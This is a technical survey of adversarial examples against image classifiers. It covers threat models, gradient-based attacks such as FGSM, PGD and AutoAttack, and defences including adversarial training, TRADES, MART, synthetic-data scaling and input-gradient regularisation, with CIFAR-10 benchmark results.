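# Defences and regularisers against adversarial attacks on neural networks: how they work, what they guarantee and how well they hold

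## How adversarial perturbations work and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a neural network that had labelled it correctly gives a different label, often with high confidence. The problem is older than modern neural networks. By 2004 spammers were getting past linear spam filters by inserting innocuous words, and in 2012 and 2013 Battista Biggio and others demonstrated attacks that used a classifier's gradients to find inputs it would misclassify. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named these inputs adversarial examples. They searched for the smallest change that would flip a network's label, and found that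 the resulting images often fooled other networks too.

Researchers have developed several kinds of defence. Some train the network on attacked images. Others make the output less sensitive to the input by using a regulariser, which is a term in the training loss or a constraint on the network that favours some functions over others. Still others train for provable bounds, limit how fast the output can change with the input, or add and remove noise at test time. To compare defences, researchers must agree on what the attacker may do and how to measure robustness.

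### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the network. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard, defines the threat model that most comparisons use. The attacker has white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the architecture and weights, and can therefore compute how the output responds to each pixel. The attacker may add to an image x any perturbation δ whose size in a stated norm stays within a budget ε. The attack succeeds if the network's top-scoring class for x + δ is not the correct label.

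White-box access is a harsh assumption that lowers a network's measured robustness. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran the same attack on a defended network using perturbations from two sources. Its accuracy was 50.0% when the perturbations were computed from the network itself and 64.2% when they were computed from an independently trained copy.

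The size of a perturbation is most commonly measured with the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δ_i|. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a colour value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and every value in the image may change at once. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the δ_i². On an image with 3,072 colour values, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change every value by about 2.3 steps out of 255, or a single value by about 127.

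Neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other, but *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) treats the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 as the weaker threat. The arithmetic supports this, since a perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

The budgets are set on the assumption that no permitted change alters what the picture shows, which is only roughly true. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the attacked CIFAR-10 images that their best network misclassified at 8/255. From this small study they estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label, so a perfect score may not be a sensible target. Norm balls also leave out rotations, colour shifts and many other changes that a real attacker could try.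 Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small ℓp perturbations as necessary but not sufficient.

### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to simple arithmetic. Take a linear classifier, which multiplies each input x_i by a weight w_i and sums the products into a score, w·x. A perturbation δ changes that score by

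w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_nδ_n.

Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker can set each δ_i anywhere between −ε and +ε, independently of the rest. A term is largest when δ_i uses the whole budget and takes the sign of its weight, δ_i = ε·sign(w_i), which contributes ε|w_i|. The worst-case shift is therefore

max w·δ = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_n|) = ε‖w‖₁,

and reversing every sign lowers the score by the same amount.

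A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072. Suppose every weight has size 0.01. Moving one colour value by 8/255 shifts the score by about 0.0003, which is negligible. Moving all of them in the right directions shifts it by 8/255 × 30.72, or about 0.96. If a positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog", a cat at 0.5 lands at −0.46. (Under the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 the worst shift is ε times the Euclidean length of w, here about 0.28, and the cat stays a cat.)

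Random noise of the same size does far less, because its contributions mostly cancel. If each colour value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, with equal probability, the typical shift in this example is 0.017, about 55 times smaller than the worst case. For weights of a given size, the worst case grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random shift grows only with the square root of that number. In experiments, Szegedy and colleagues also found that networks still classified about half of a set of digits correctly under heavy random noise, but none under much subtler adversarial changes.

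Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, are linear enough for the sum above to apply, because designers choose components that behave linearly over wide ranges to make training easy. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in different linear regions of the network, and that there is significantly more non-linearity along the attack direction than along a random one. The sum still explains how thousands of negligible changes can add up to a large one, but it does not justify extrapolating in a straight line from the original image to the edge of the budget. An attacker does better to recompute the direction along the way.

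### From a single step to AutoAttack

An attack tries to increase some quantity, usually the cross-entropy loss L, which is −log of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class y. Backpropagation, which computes gradients with respect to the weights during training, can also compute the gradient of L with respect to every colour value.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, treats the loss as linear around x and takes the worst ℓ∞ step in one go:

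x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one forward and one backward pass. For logistic regression, the linear two-class model, it finds the exact worst-case perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. Their budget of 0.25 was large, but the digits are close to pure black and white and stay legible to people at that level.

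Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. Despite the name, the attacker climbs the loss:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every colour value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project back into the allowed set: return any value that has strayed more than ε from its original, or outside the range 0 to 1, to the nearest permitted value.
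5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

For an ℓ2 budget, step 3 follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and step 4 shrinks δ whenever it is longer than ε.

Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. One of their CIFAR-10 networks scored 87.3% on untouched images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. These scores all come from the same network, so an accuracy under attack means little unless the attack is specified. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

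In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) showed that ordinary PGD can fail badly, and attributed this to its fixed step size and choice of loss. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and needs no tuning.

The first attack, APGD-CE, keeps the cross-entropy loss but adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε to explore the whole allowed region. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

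APGD-DLR, the second, replaces the loss. Cross-entropy has a weakness that a defence can exploit, even by accident: when the network gives the correct class a probability very near 1, the gradient shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a network's logits (its raw class scores) by a large constant produces this effect without changing a single decision. The difference-of-logits-ratio loss is immune to such rescaling:

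DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_{π1} − z_{π3}),

where z_y is the logit of the correct class and z_{π1} and z_{π3} are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by a constant changes the numerator and the denominator alike, so the ratio stays put. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn. The difference can be drastic: one published defence kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE and 0.00% under APGD-DLR.

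The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary between the correct class and a target class, and succeeds if that perturbation is within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, using only the network's output scores and up to 5,000 queries per image. It is usually the weakest of the four on CIFAR-10, but it reveals weaknesses in defences whose gradients mislead the other three. On one such network, FAB found no adversarial examples and accuracy stayed at 79.28%, while Square Attack cut it to 20.44%.

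AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. On a network trained by Mądry's method, the four attacks on their own left accuracies of 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10%; together they left 44.04%. Some evaluators now run smaller tests to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB because it is much less effective than the other attacks, and tests on a quarter of the images. Omitting FAB probably makes little difference on most networks, although it was the strongest single attack on a handful of those Croce and Hein tested. Testing on 2,500 images instead of 10,000 adds a sampling error of about one percentage point. Bartoldson and colleagues used a 40-step PGD attack for their larger experiments because it takes far less computation than AutoAttack and tends to give an accuracy only about a point higher.

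AutoAttack remains the standard tool, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) confirms. But it is a fixed procedure, and an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of a particular defence, sometimes reduces the model's accuracy further. This is especially true against gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

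### Three accuracies and their order

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack. Certified accuracy is the share that it has been proved to classify correctly under every perturbation within the budget.

What one would like to know is a fourth number, the true robust accuracy: the share of images for which no successful perturbation exists, whether or not anyone can find or rule one out. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, as Croce and colleagues note, even for networks with a single layer, so in practice researchers bracket it. Sort the test images that a network gets right into four groups:

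- images with a proof of robustness
- images that are robust but lack a proof
- images that have an adversarial example which the attack missed
- images that the attack broke

Certified accuracy counts only the images with a proof. True robust accuracy adds the robust images without one. Empirical robust accuracy adds the attack's misses as well. Hence

certified ≤ true ≤ empirical ≤ clean,

provided that all four figures refer to the same network, images and budget. A better verifier raises the lower bound and a better attack reduces the upper one, while the network itself stays the same.

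The width of the bracket between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack depends on how the network was trained. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained the same seven-layer network in different ways for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. After training on PGD examples, it scored 78.71% on clean images and 35.93% under attack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Its true robust accuracy could in principle lie anywhere from about zero to 35.93%. After training with interval bound propagation, which pushes a lower and an upper bound for every unit through the network layer by layer, it scored 48.51% clean, 35.48% under attack and 35.28% certified. This narrows the true robust accuracy to a range of 0.2 points, but clean accuracy is 30 points lower than with PGD training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis,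 Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports a more recent method with a bracket of 35.84% to 36.69% and clean accuracy of 53.69%.

The PGD-trained network's certified score is near zero because certification could prove robustness for almost none of its inputs, which doesn't show that the network is fragile. Croce and colleagues leave certified scores off their leaderboard because attacks usually give a much closer bound on true robust accuracy than certification does for networks that weren't trained to be certified.

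### The recurring benchmarks

Most results in this field come from four image datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour pictures of everyday objects and animals. ImageNet contains full-size photographs, and Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version suited to certified training, which still takes too much computation on large images. The averages below are Bunzel's and cover 186 defended models from the leaderboard.

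| Dataset | Usual image size | Classes | Usual budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 | 1,000 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |
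| Tiny ImageNet | 64 × 64 | 200 | ℓ∞, 1/255 | – | – | – |

Work on certified training also uses a smaller budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, and budgets of 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Scores at different budgets are not comparable. A certified result at 2/255 can look impressive beside an empirical one at 8/255 simply because the budget is smaller.

RobustBench's baseline with no defence is an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network 28 layers deep and ten times the usual width, which classifies 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, its accuracy falls to 0% because the attack finds a perturbation that causes a misclassification for every one of those images. The top entry on the same leaderboard in April 2026, from Bartoldson and colleagues, scored 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack.

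## Training on attacked examples

The ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench at 8/255 all use adversarial training, which means training on inputs that an attack has perturbed to raise the network's loss. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM as the attack in 2014, and Mądry and colleagues used PGD in 2017.

Adversarial training optimises almost exactly what the defender wants, a low loss under attack. It works with any architecture that has gradients, and the finished network runs as fast as an undefended one. Its robustness has also held up well in later tests. On the leaderboard for AutoAttack, which was published three years later, the network of Mądry and colleagues scores less than two percentage points below the accuracy they had measured with twenty steps of PGD, while four other defences from 2019 and 2020 keep less than 2% accuracy. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) note in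 *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that the leaderboard excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation at test time, so it somewhat favours adversarial training by leaving out some possible rivals.

### The min–max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

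min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the network against it. If the worst-case cross-entropy loss on an image is below log 2, the network gives the correct class a probability above one half for every allowed perturbation, so no attack within the budget can succeed on that image. Solving the inner problem exactly would therefore provide a guarantee for any such image. PGD solves it only approximately, so adversarial training produces empirical robustness but no certificate.

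One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image. Ten steps of 2/255 from a random start is a common choice.
3. Replace each image with its attacked version and keep the original label.
4. Compute the average loss on the attacked batch and its gradient with respect to the weights.
5. Move the weights a small step against that gradient.
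6. Discard the attacked images, because a perturbation that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

Step 2 takes most of the computation. If one forward pass through the network counts as one unit, a backward pass that computes gradients for the weights takes about two, so an ordinary training step takes about three. Each attack step takes about two units, one forward and one backward, because it needs gradients only for the image. Ten attack steps followed by an ordinary update therefore take about 23 units, nearly eight times as much as an ordinary training step.

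### Why the gradient at the worst case is usable

Step 4 treats the attacked image as fixed data, but the worst perturbation δ* changes with the weights. The gradient might therefore seem to need an extra term to account for this change.

Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, shows that it doesn't. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image. If the set of allowed perturbations is closed and bounded, and the loss is smooth in the weights, then the rate at which φ changes as the weights move in a direction h is

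φ′(θ; h) = max over all worst-case δ* of h · ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

When there is a single worst-case perturbation, this reduces to ∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y), the gradient that step 4 computes. Although δ* changes with θ, this adds no term to the gradient because δ* already maximises the loss, so to first order no small allowed shift in δ* can increase the loss.

For the linear classifier from the previous section, the gradient of the worst-case margin is the same as the gradient computed with the attacked image held fixed. With labels y = ±1, the attacker's best perturbation is δ* = −yε·sign(w), so the worst-case margin is y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁. Its gradient with respect to w is yx − ε·sign(w). Holding x + δ* fixed and differentiating y·w·(x + δ*) gives y(x + δ*), which equals yx − ε·sign(w) because y² = 1.

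Real networks do not always satisfy the theorem's conditions. Many use components with kinks, where the gradient jumps, although training rarely reaches one exactly. Two perturbations can also tie for the highest loss. If their gradients push the weights in opposing directions, a step that lowers the loss at one can raise it at the other, which raises the maximum. When there are ties, the theorem guarantees a descent direction only if the step lowers the loss at every tied perturbation.

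Exact ties are improbable, but near-ties seem to be common. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD, they found many separate local maxima with similar losses. The perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another, and the loss was lower along the line between any two of them. The attack needs to find only one of these maxima, since all are about equally damaging, but a training step that corrects for one perturbation may leave the network vulnerable to others. Training addresses this by starting each attack from a new random point and repeating the process over many thousands of batches.

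If PGD stops at a local maximum well below the true one, the theorem still applies to a smaller region around the point it found, where that point is the worst. The update then makes the network more robust to that perturbation and its neighbours, but not necessarily to others within the budget. The training loss is now only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so reducing it doesn't guarantee that the worst-case loss is small. The optimiser can also reduce the training loss by making the attack fail to find damaging perturbations, without making the network robust. This sometimes happens when the attack is a single step, and robust accuracy then collapses, as a later section describes. Ten steps with a random start make this much less likely, but only a separate, stronger attack on the finished network can show that it hasn't happened.

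### TRADES, MART and weight perturbation

Mądry's objective trains only on attacked images, and it gives no direct control over how much clean accuracy to give up. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and others introduced in 2019, separates the two concerns. It starts from an identity:

robust error = clean error + boundary error,

where boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a wrong answer. The leaderboard's version of Mądry's network has a clean error of 12.86% and a boundary error of 43.10%, as far as AutoAttack can measure it. The TRADES network of the same size has 15.08% and 31.84%. It misclassifies about two more clean images in every hundred, and attacks break eleven fewer.

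Neither kind of error is differentiable, so Zhang and others derived a bound that replaces them with smooth losses. For two classes, let f(x) be a score whose sign is the prediction, and let φ be a decreasing loss, such as a suitably scaled logistic loss, with φ(0) ≥ 1. Then for any λ > 0,

R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ) + E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} φ(f(x + δ)·f(x)/λ) ].

Here R_rob is the robust error, R*_nat is the lowest clean error that any classifier could achieve, R_φ is the average smooth loss on clean images, and R*_φ is its lowest possible value. The function ψ⁻¹ depends only on the choice of φ and converts excess loss into excess error. The last term is at least as large as the boundary error. If an image lies within ε of the decision boundary, some allowed perturbation makes the product f(x + δ)f(x) zero or negative, and φ is then at least 1, so the term counts every vulnerable image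 at least once.

The version for many classes keeps the shape of the bound, although the theorem itself covers only two:

L_TRADES = −log p_y(x) + β · max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ),

where p(x) is the network's vector of class probabilities and KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k/q_k) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two vectors agree and grows as they part. The first term asks for correct answers on clean images. The second asks the network to give the same answer under attack, and β sets how much that matters. The attack inside TRADES maximises the divergence instead of the cross-entropy loss, and it must start from a random point because the divergence is flat at δ = 0. No label appears in the second term, so it can also use unlabelled images.

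TRADES needs the model's predictions on clean images as well as attacked ones. Bartoldson and colleagues count the compute for a training step with a ten-step attack as equal to 27 forward passes: 21 for the attack (including one on the clean images), two to evaluate the loss and four for a backward pass over a batch of double size. This count is the source of the common figure that adversarial training takes nine times as much compute per step as ordinary training.

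Raising the penalty weight β does not always increase robustness. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested different values of β on a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns which patches are relevant to one another. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.22% to 70.69%. Robustness was highest at β = 3, whereas earlier work on WideResNets had settled on 5.

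MART, which Yisen Wang and others published in 2020, gives more weight to images that the network already finds hard. With x̂ for the attacked image, its loss is

L_MART = −log p_y(x̂) − log(1 − max_{k≠y} p_k(x̂)) + β · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x̂) ) · (1 − p_y(x)).

The first two terms raise the probability of the correct class and lower that of the strongest wrong class, both on the attacked image. The last factor multiplies the consistency penalty by one minus the correct-class probability on the clean image. An image with a correct-class probability of 0.9 therefore gets a tenth of the full penalty, and one at 0.2 gets four fifths. MART's leaderboard entry reaches 56.29%, but it was trained with extra real images, so it is not comparable with the 53.08% that TRADES reaches without them.

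Adversarial weight perturbation, from Dongxian Wu, Shu-Tao Xia and Yisen Wang in 2020, attacks the weights as well as the images:

min_θ max_v E_(x,y) [ max_δ L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ], with ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖θ_l‖ for every layer l.

After the usual attack on the images, the optimiser takes a gradient ascent step to find a small change v to the weights θ that raises the loss on the whole batch. It then computes the gradient at θ + v and applies it to θ. The bound on v is set relative to the size of each layer's weights, which can differ greatly between layers. The aim is to find weights where the loss stays low even if they shift a little, since solutions that depend on exact weights tend to carry over poorly to new images. The extra forward and backward pass adds little computation compared with ten attack steps, and the method can be added to either Mądry's loss or TRADES.

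Other variants change what the attacked prediction should match. Inverse adversarial training perturbs an image to lower its loss and uses the resulting high-confidence prediction as the target. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, found that much of this confidence came from the image's background. When they masked the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs, accuracy dropped sharply for some classes and rose for others, so simply suppressing backgrounds is a poor remedy. Their method estimates whether the background helps in each image and corrects the target accordingly.

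### Robust overfitting

In 2020, Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter drew attention to robust overfitting, a problem that complicates any comparison of these losses. Partway through adversarial training, usually soon after the first cut in the learning rate, accuracy on attacked test images begins to fall. The training loss keeps improving and clean test accuracy holds steady, so the problem is visible only when held-out images are attacked. Ordinary networks can memorise their training images and still do well on new ones, but adversarially trained networks that do this become considerably less accurate on new attacked images.

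A likely reason is that robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification. A robust classifier has to be right throughout a box around each of the 50,000 training points, not just at the points themselves. A large network can achieve this by bending its decision boundary around each training image, but those bends don't help around new images.

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. Zekai Wang and others, whose 2023 recipe most recent work follows, set aside 1,024 training images, attacked them with 40 steps of PGD after every pass through the data, and kept the weights that did best. Rice and others used Mądry's loss with early stopping on a network twice as wide as the TRADES one and scored 53.42% under AutoAttack, slightly above the TRADES result. They argued that early stopping could match nearly all the gains that published improvements to adversarial training had reported.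 The difference in width makes it hard to isolate the effect of early stopping in this comparison. Still, some of TRADES's nine-point lead over Mądry's original network probably came from stopping training at a better time rather than from the new loss.

Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights, θ̄ ← τθ̄ + (1 − τ)θ, and uses θ̄ as the final network. The current leaderboard record uses τ = 0.995, which averages over roughly the last 200 updates. Late in training, each update fits the weights to the quirks of a particular batch. Averaging cancels much of this effect and tends to reach flat regions of the loss, which weight perturbation is also designed to find.

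The most effective remedy has been to train on more images. Diffusion models, which learn to generate pictures by removing noise step by step, can supply millions of labelled CIFAR-10 images. The usual generators add variety but no new photographs, because they learn from the same 50,000 training images as the classifier. This variety lets the classifier train for a very long time while seldom seeing the same synthetic image twice. In the record run of Bartoldson and colleagues, the network saw 500 million images, counting repeats, of which one in eight was real. Each synthetic image appeared about one and a half times on average, while each real one appeared about 1,250 times, apparently without harm.

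Wu and colleagues measured the effect of the mixture on a vision transformer, using 40 steps of PGD as the attack:

| Share of synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Even a tenth helped a great deal, and removing the real images lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. They also kept the final weights instead of stopping early. Training for 6,000 passes rather than 2,000 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.31% to 72.52%, whereas robust overfitting would have lowered it.

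It is less clear what makes a synthetic image useful. Bartoldson and colleagues used seven generator settings and scored their output by Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical distance between generated and real images. The best scored 1.65 and the worst 35.54. Better images gave lower loss for the same compute and changed the best way to divide that compute between network size and number of images. With the worst images, the ideal network size grew as compute to the power 0.73 and the ideal number of images as compute to the power 0.27, while with good images both exponents were close to 0.5. Huang and colleagues suspect that realism may not be the main factor, because diffusion images are also easier to classify than real ones. They found that a network trained with synthetic data needed 11 directions in its feature space to keep 99% of its clean accuracy, against 14 for a network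 trained without it. This is suggestive, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence for their explanation.

Overfitting may not always be harmful. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that simplified transformers can fit their attacked training data almost perfectly and still be robust on new data, if the perturbation budget is moderate and the signal is strong enough relative to the noise.

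### Where the gains on CIFAR-10 came from

The leaderboard makes it possible to roughly separate these influences. The scores below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and each is the lowest accuracy the leaderboard records for that network. The WideResNet column gives each network's depth and width.

| Year | What was new | WideResNet | Added images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
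| 2017 | PGD training | 34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2020 | Weight perturbation | 34-10 | none | 85.36% | 56.17% |
| 2020 | Larger network, tuned recipe | 70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | Synthetic images | 70-16 | 1 million | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 2021 | More synthetic images | 70-16 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | Better diffusion model | 70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
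| 2024 | Compute-efficient scaling | 94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

From 2017 to 2020, new losses and better training schedules together raised accuracy under attack by 12 points on a network of fixed size with no added images. The architecture was also fixed during the rise from 57.14% to 70.69%. Most of those 13.6 points must come from the added images, although augmentation and other training details changed too. The final three points came from a larger network, more images and a better balance between the two.

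At first, without added images, moving from WideResNet-34-10 to the much larger WideResNet-70-16 raised the score by only about one point. With a million synthetic images and an otherwise similar recipe, the scores were 56.66% for a small ResNet-18, 60.73% for WideResNet-28-10 and 64.20% for WideResNet-70-16. Mądry and colleagues had already argued that robust networks need more capacity because their decision boundaries have to be more complicated. Large networks benefited from that capacity only when they had enough data to avoid overfitting.

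Models trained with synthetic images have also outperformed those trained with extra real ones. The best WideResNet-70-16 trained with extra photographs reached 66.56% in 2021, four points below the best trained with diffusion images in 2023. The 2023 recipe used far more images and trained for longer, so the gap does not prove that a generated image is more useful for training than a photograph.

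A better loss still helps, but by less as the training data grows. Jiequan Cui and others modified the divergence term in TRADES in 2024. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, the modified loss raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 55.27% to 57.15% without synthetic images, but only from 67.31% to 67.75% with 20 million of them. The networks used with and without synthetic images differed slightly. Even so, many refinements of the loss seem to have partly compensated for a shortage of data.

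### The record and its recipe

Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% using mostly existing methods. They used TRADES with β = 5 and a ten-step attack, weight averaging, and label smoothing of 0.1, which shifts a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others. The images came from three of their best generators. Their contribution was to choose how large the network and the dataset should be. They trained more than 200 networks, fitted curves that predict the loss from network size, image count and image quality, and concluded that the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on.

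To test this, they trained a network of 79 million weights with the same compute as the previous record holder, which had 267 million. The smaller network scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. They then scaled up to 366 million weights and 500 million images seen during training, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Based on their curves, they predict that gains from further scaling will slow and eventually level off.

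Wu and colleagues have since beaten the record, although their result was not on the leaderboard as of April 2026. Their largest vision transformer scored 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images, 1.3 and 2.1 points above the leaderboard's best. They compared it only with an older score of 71.07%, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. They used TRADES and 50 million synthetic images, a sixth as many as Bartoldson and colleagues, but trained for 10,000 passes of 50,000 images each, giving the same total of 500 million images seen. At the speed they report, the run would take about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, which is part of one of Google's machine-learning supercomputers.

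The new architecture accounts for only part of the gain. A smaller transformer, with a third of the weights of WideResNet-70-16 and little more than half the computation per image, scored 71.31% after 2,000 passes, against 70.69% for the WideResNet. Enlarging the transformer added 0.9 points, tripling the smaller one's training time added 1.2, and combining the larger network with five times the training added 3.7. The transformer trained poorly with the standard optimiser and needed a different one, which made almost no difference to a WideResNet. On CIFAR-100 the same approach scored 44.07%, above the best RobustBench score of 42.66%.

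Two other reported results are higher than 73.71%, but neither clearly beats it. Adding the MeanSparse operator to the record-holding network after training gave 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gives the same network a new final layer, which classifies images by their distance to typical examples of each class. This raised accuracy under attack from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. Those scores come from a quarter of the test images and an attack designed for that layer, so they aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

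Huang and colleagues have found another use for the diffusion model. Besides generating training images, it contains internal features that withstand small perturbations fairly well. For each training image, they add a little noise, pass it through the frozen diffusion model and record the features d. The classifier meanwhile processes the attacked version of the image and produces features h, which a small trainable network g translates into the diffusion model's feature space. The training loss becomes

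L = L_TRADES − λ · cos( g(h), d ),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and λ = 1.2. The term rewards the classifier for seeing in the attacked image what the diffusion model sees in the original. Training takes about 4% longer, and at test time the classifier runs alone.

On a WideResNet-28-10 with 20 million synthetic images, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 67.31% to 67.86% and clean accuracy from 92.44% to 93.17%. The gain in robustness is small but was consistent over three runs, with a spread of 0.03 points. A vision transformer trained with 50 million images went from 71.31% to 72.03%. As with Cui's loss, the benefit was larger without synthetic images, at 2.4 points.

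The improvement seems to depend on features learned by generating images. Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model as the target with the same kind of encoder trained to classify noisy images. With a million synthetic images, accuracy under attack fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, below the 63.35% that the standard recipe scores without such a target. On ImageNet, they tried features from three widely used image encoders, DINOv3, MAE and CLIP, and training collapsed within a few passes every time, even after they cut λ to 0.1.

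## Penalising sensitivity to the input

Adversarial training uses most of its computation to find perturbations, which it then discards. A regulariser can reduce a network's sensitivity to its input without searching for perturbations. It adds a term to the training loss that is large when small input changes would change the output a lot, and the optimiser lowers this term along with the classification loss.

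Training with a penalty on the input gradient can be faster than adversarial training. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with such a penalty in about five hours on one graphics card, while seven-step adversarial training took twelve. By keeping the gradient small, a penalty can also limit how fast the loss rises in every direction, whereas an adversarial training step corrects for only one perturbation. Training involves no attack, so it can't fail because the attack was too weak. The penalty directly measures the property that the defender wants, so anyone can check during training whether the network is acquiring it.

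The main difficulty is that a gradient describes how the network behaves only very close to an image, and an attack with a budget of 8/255 may move well beyond that region. The penalties below differ mostly in how they deal with this.

### The first-order derivation

The derivation repeats the earlier arithmetic for a linear classifier, with the gradient of the loss in place of the weights. Write g for ∇ₓL(x, y). For a small perturbation δ,

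L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ.

As with the linear classifier, the largest value of g·δ is ε‖g‖₁ under an ℓ∞ budget and ε‖g‖₂ under an ℓ2 budget. For any ℓp budget,

max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

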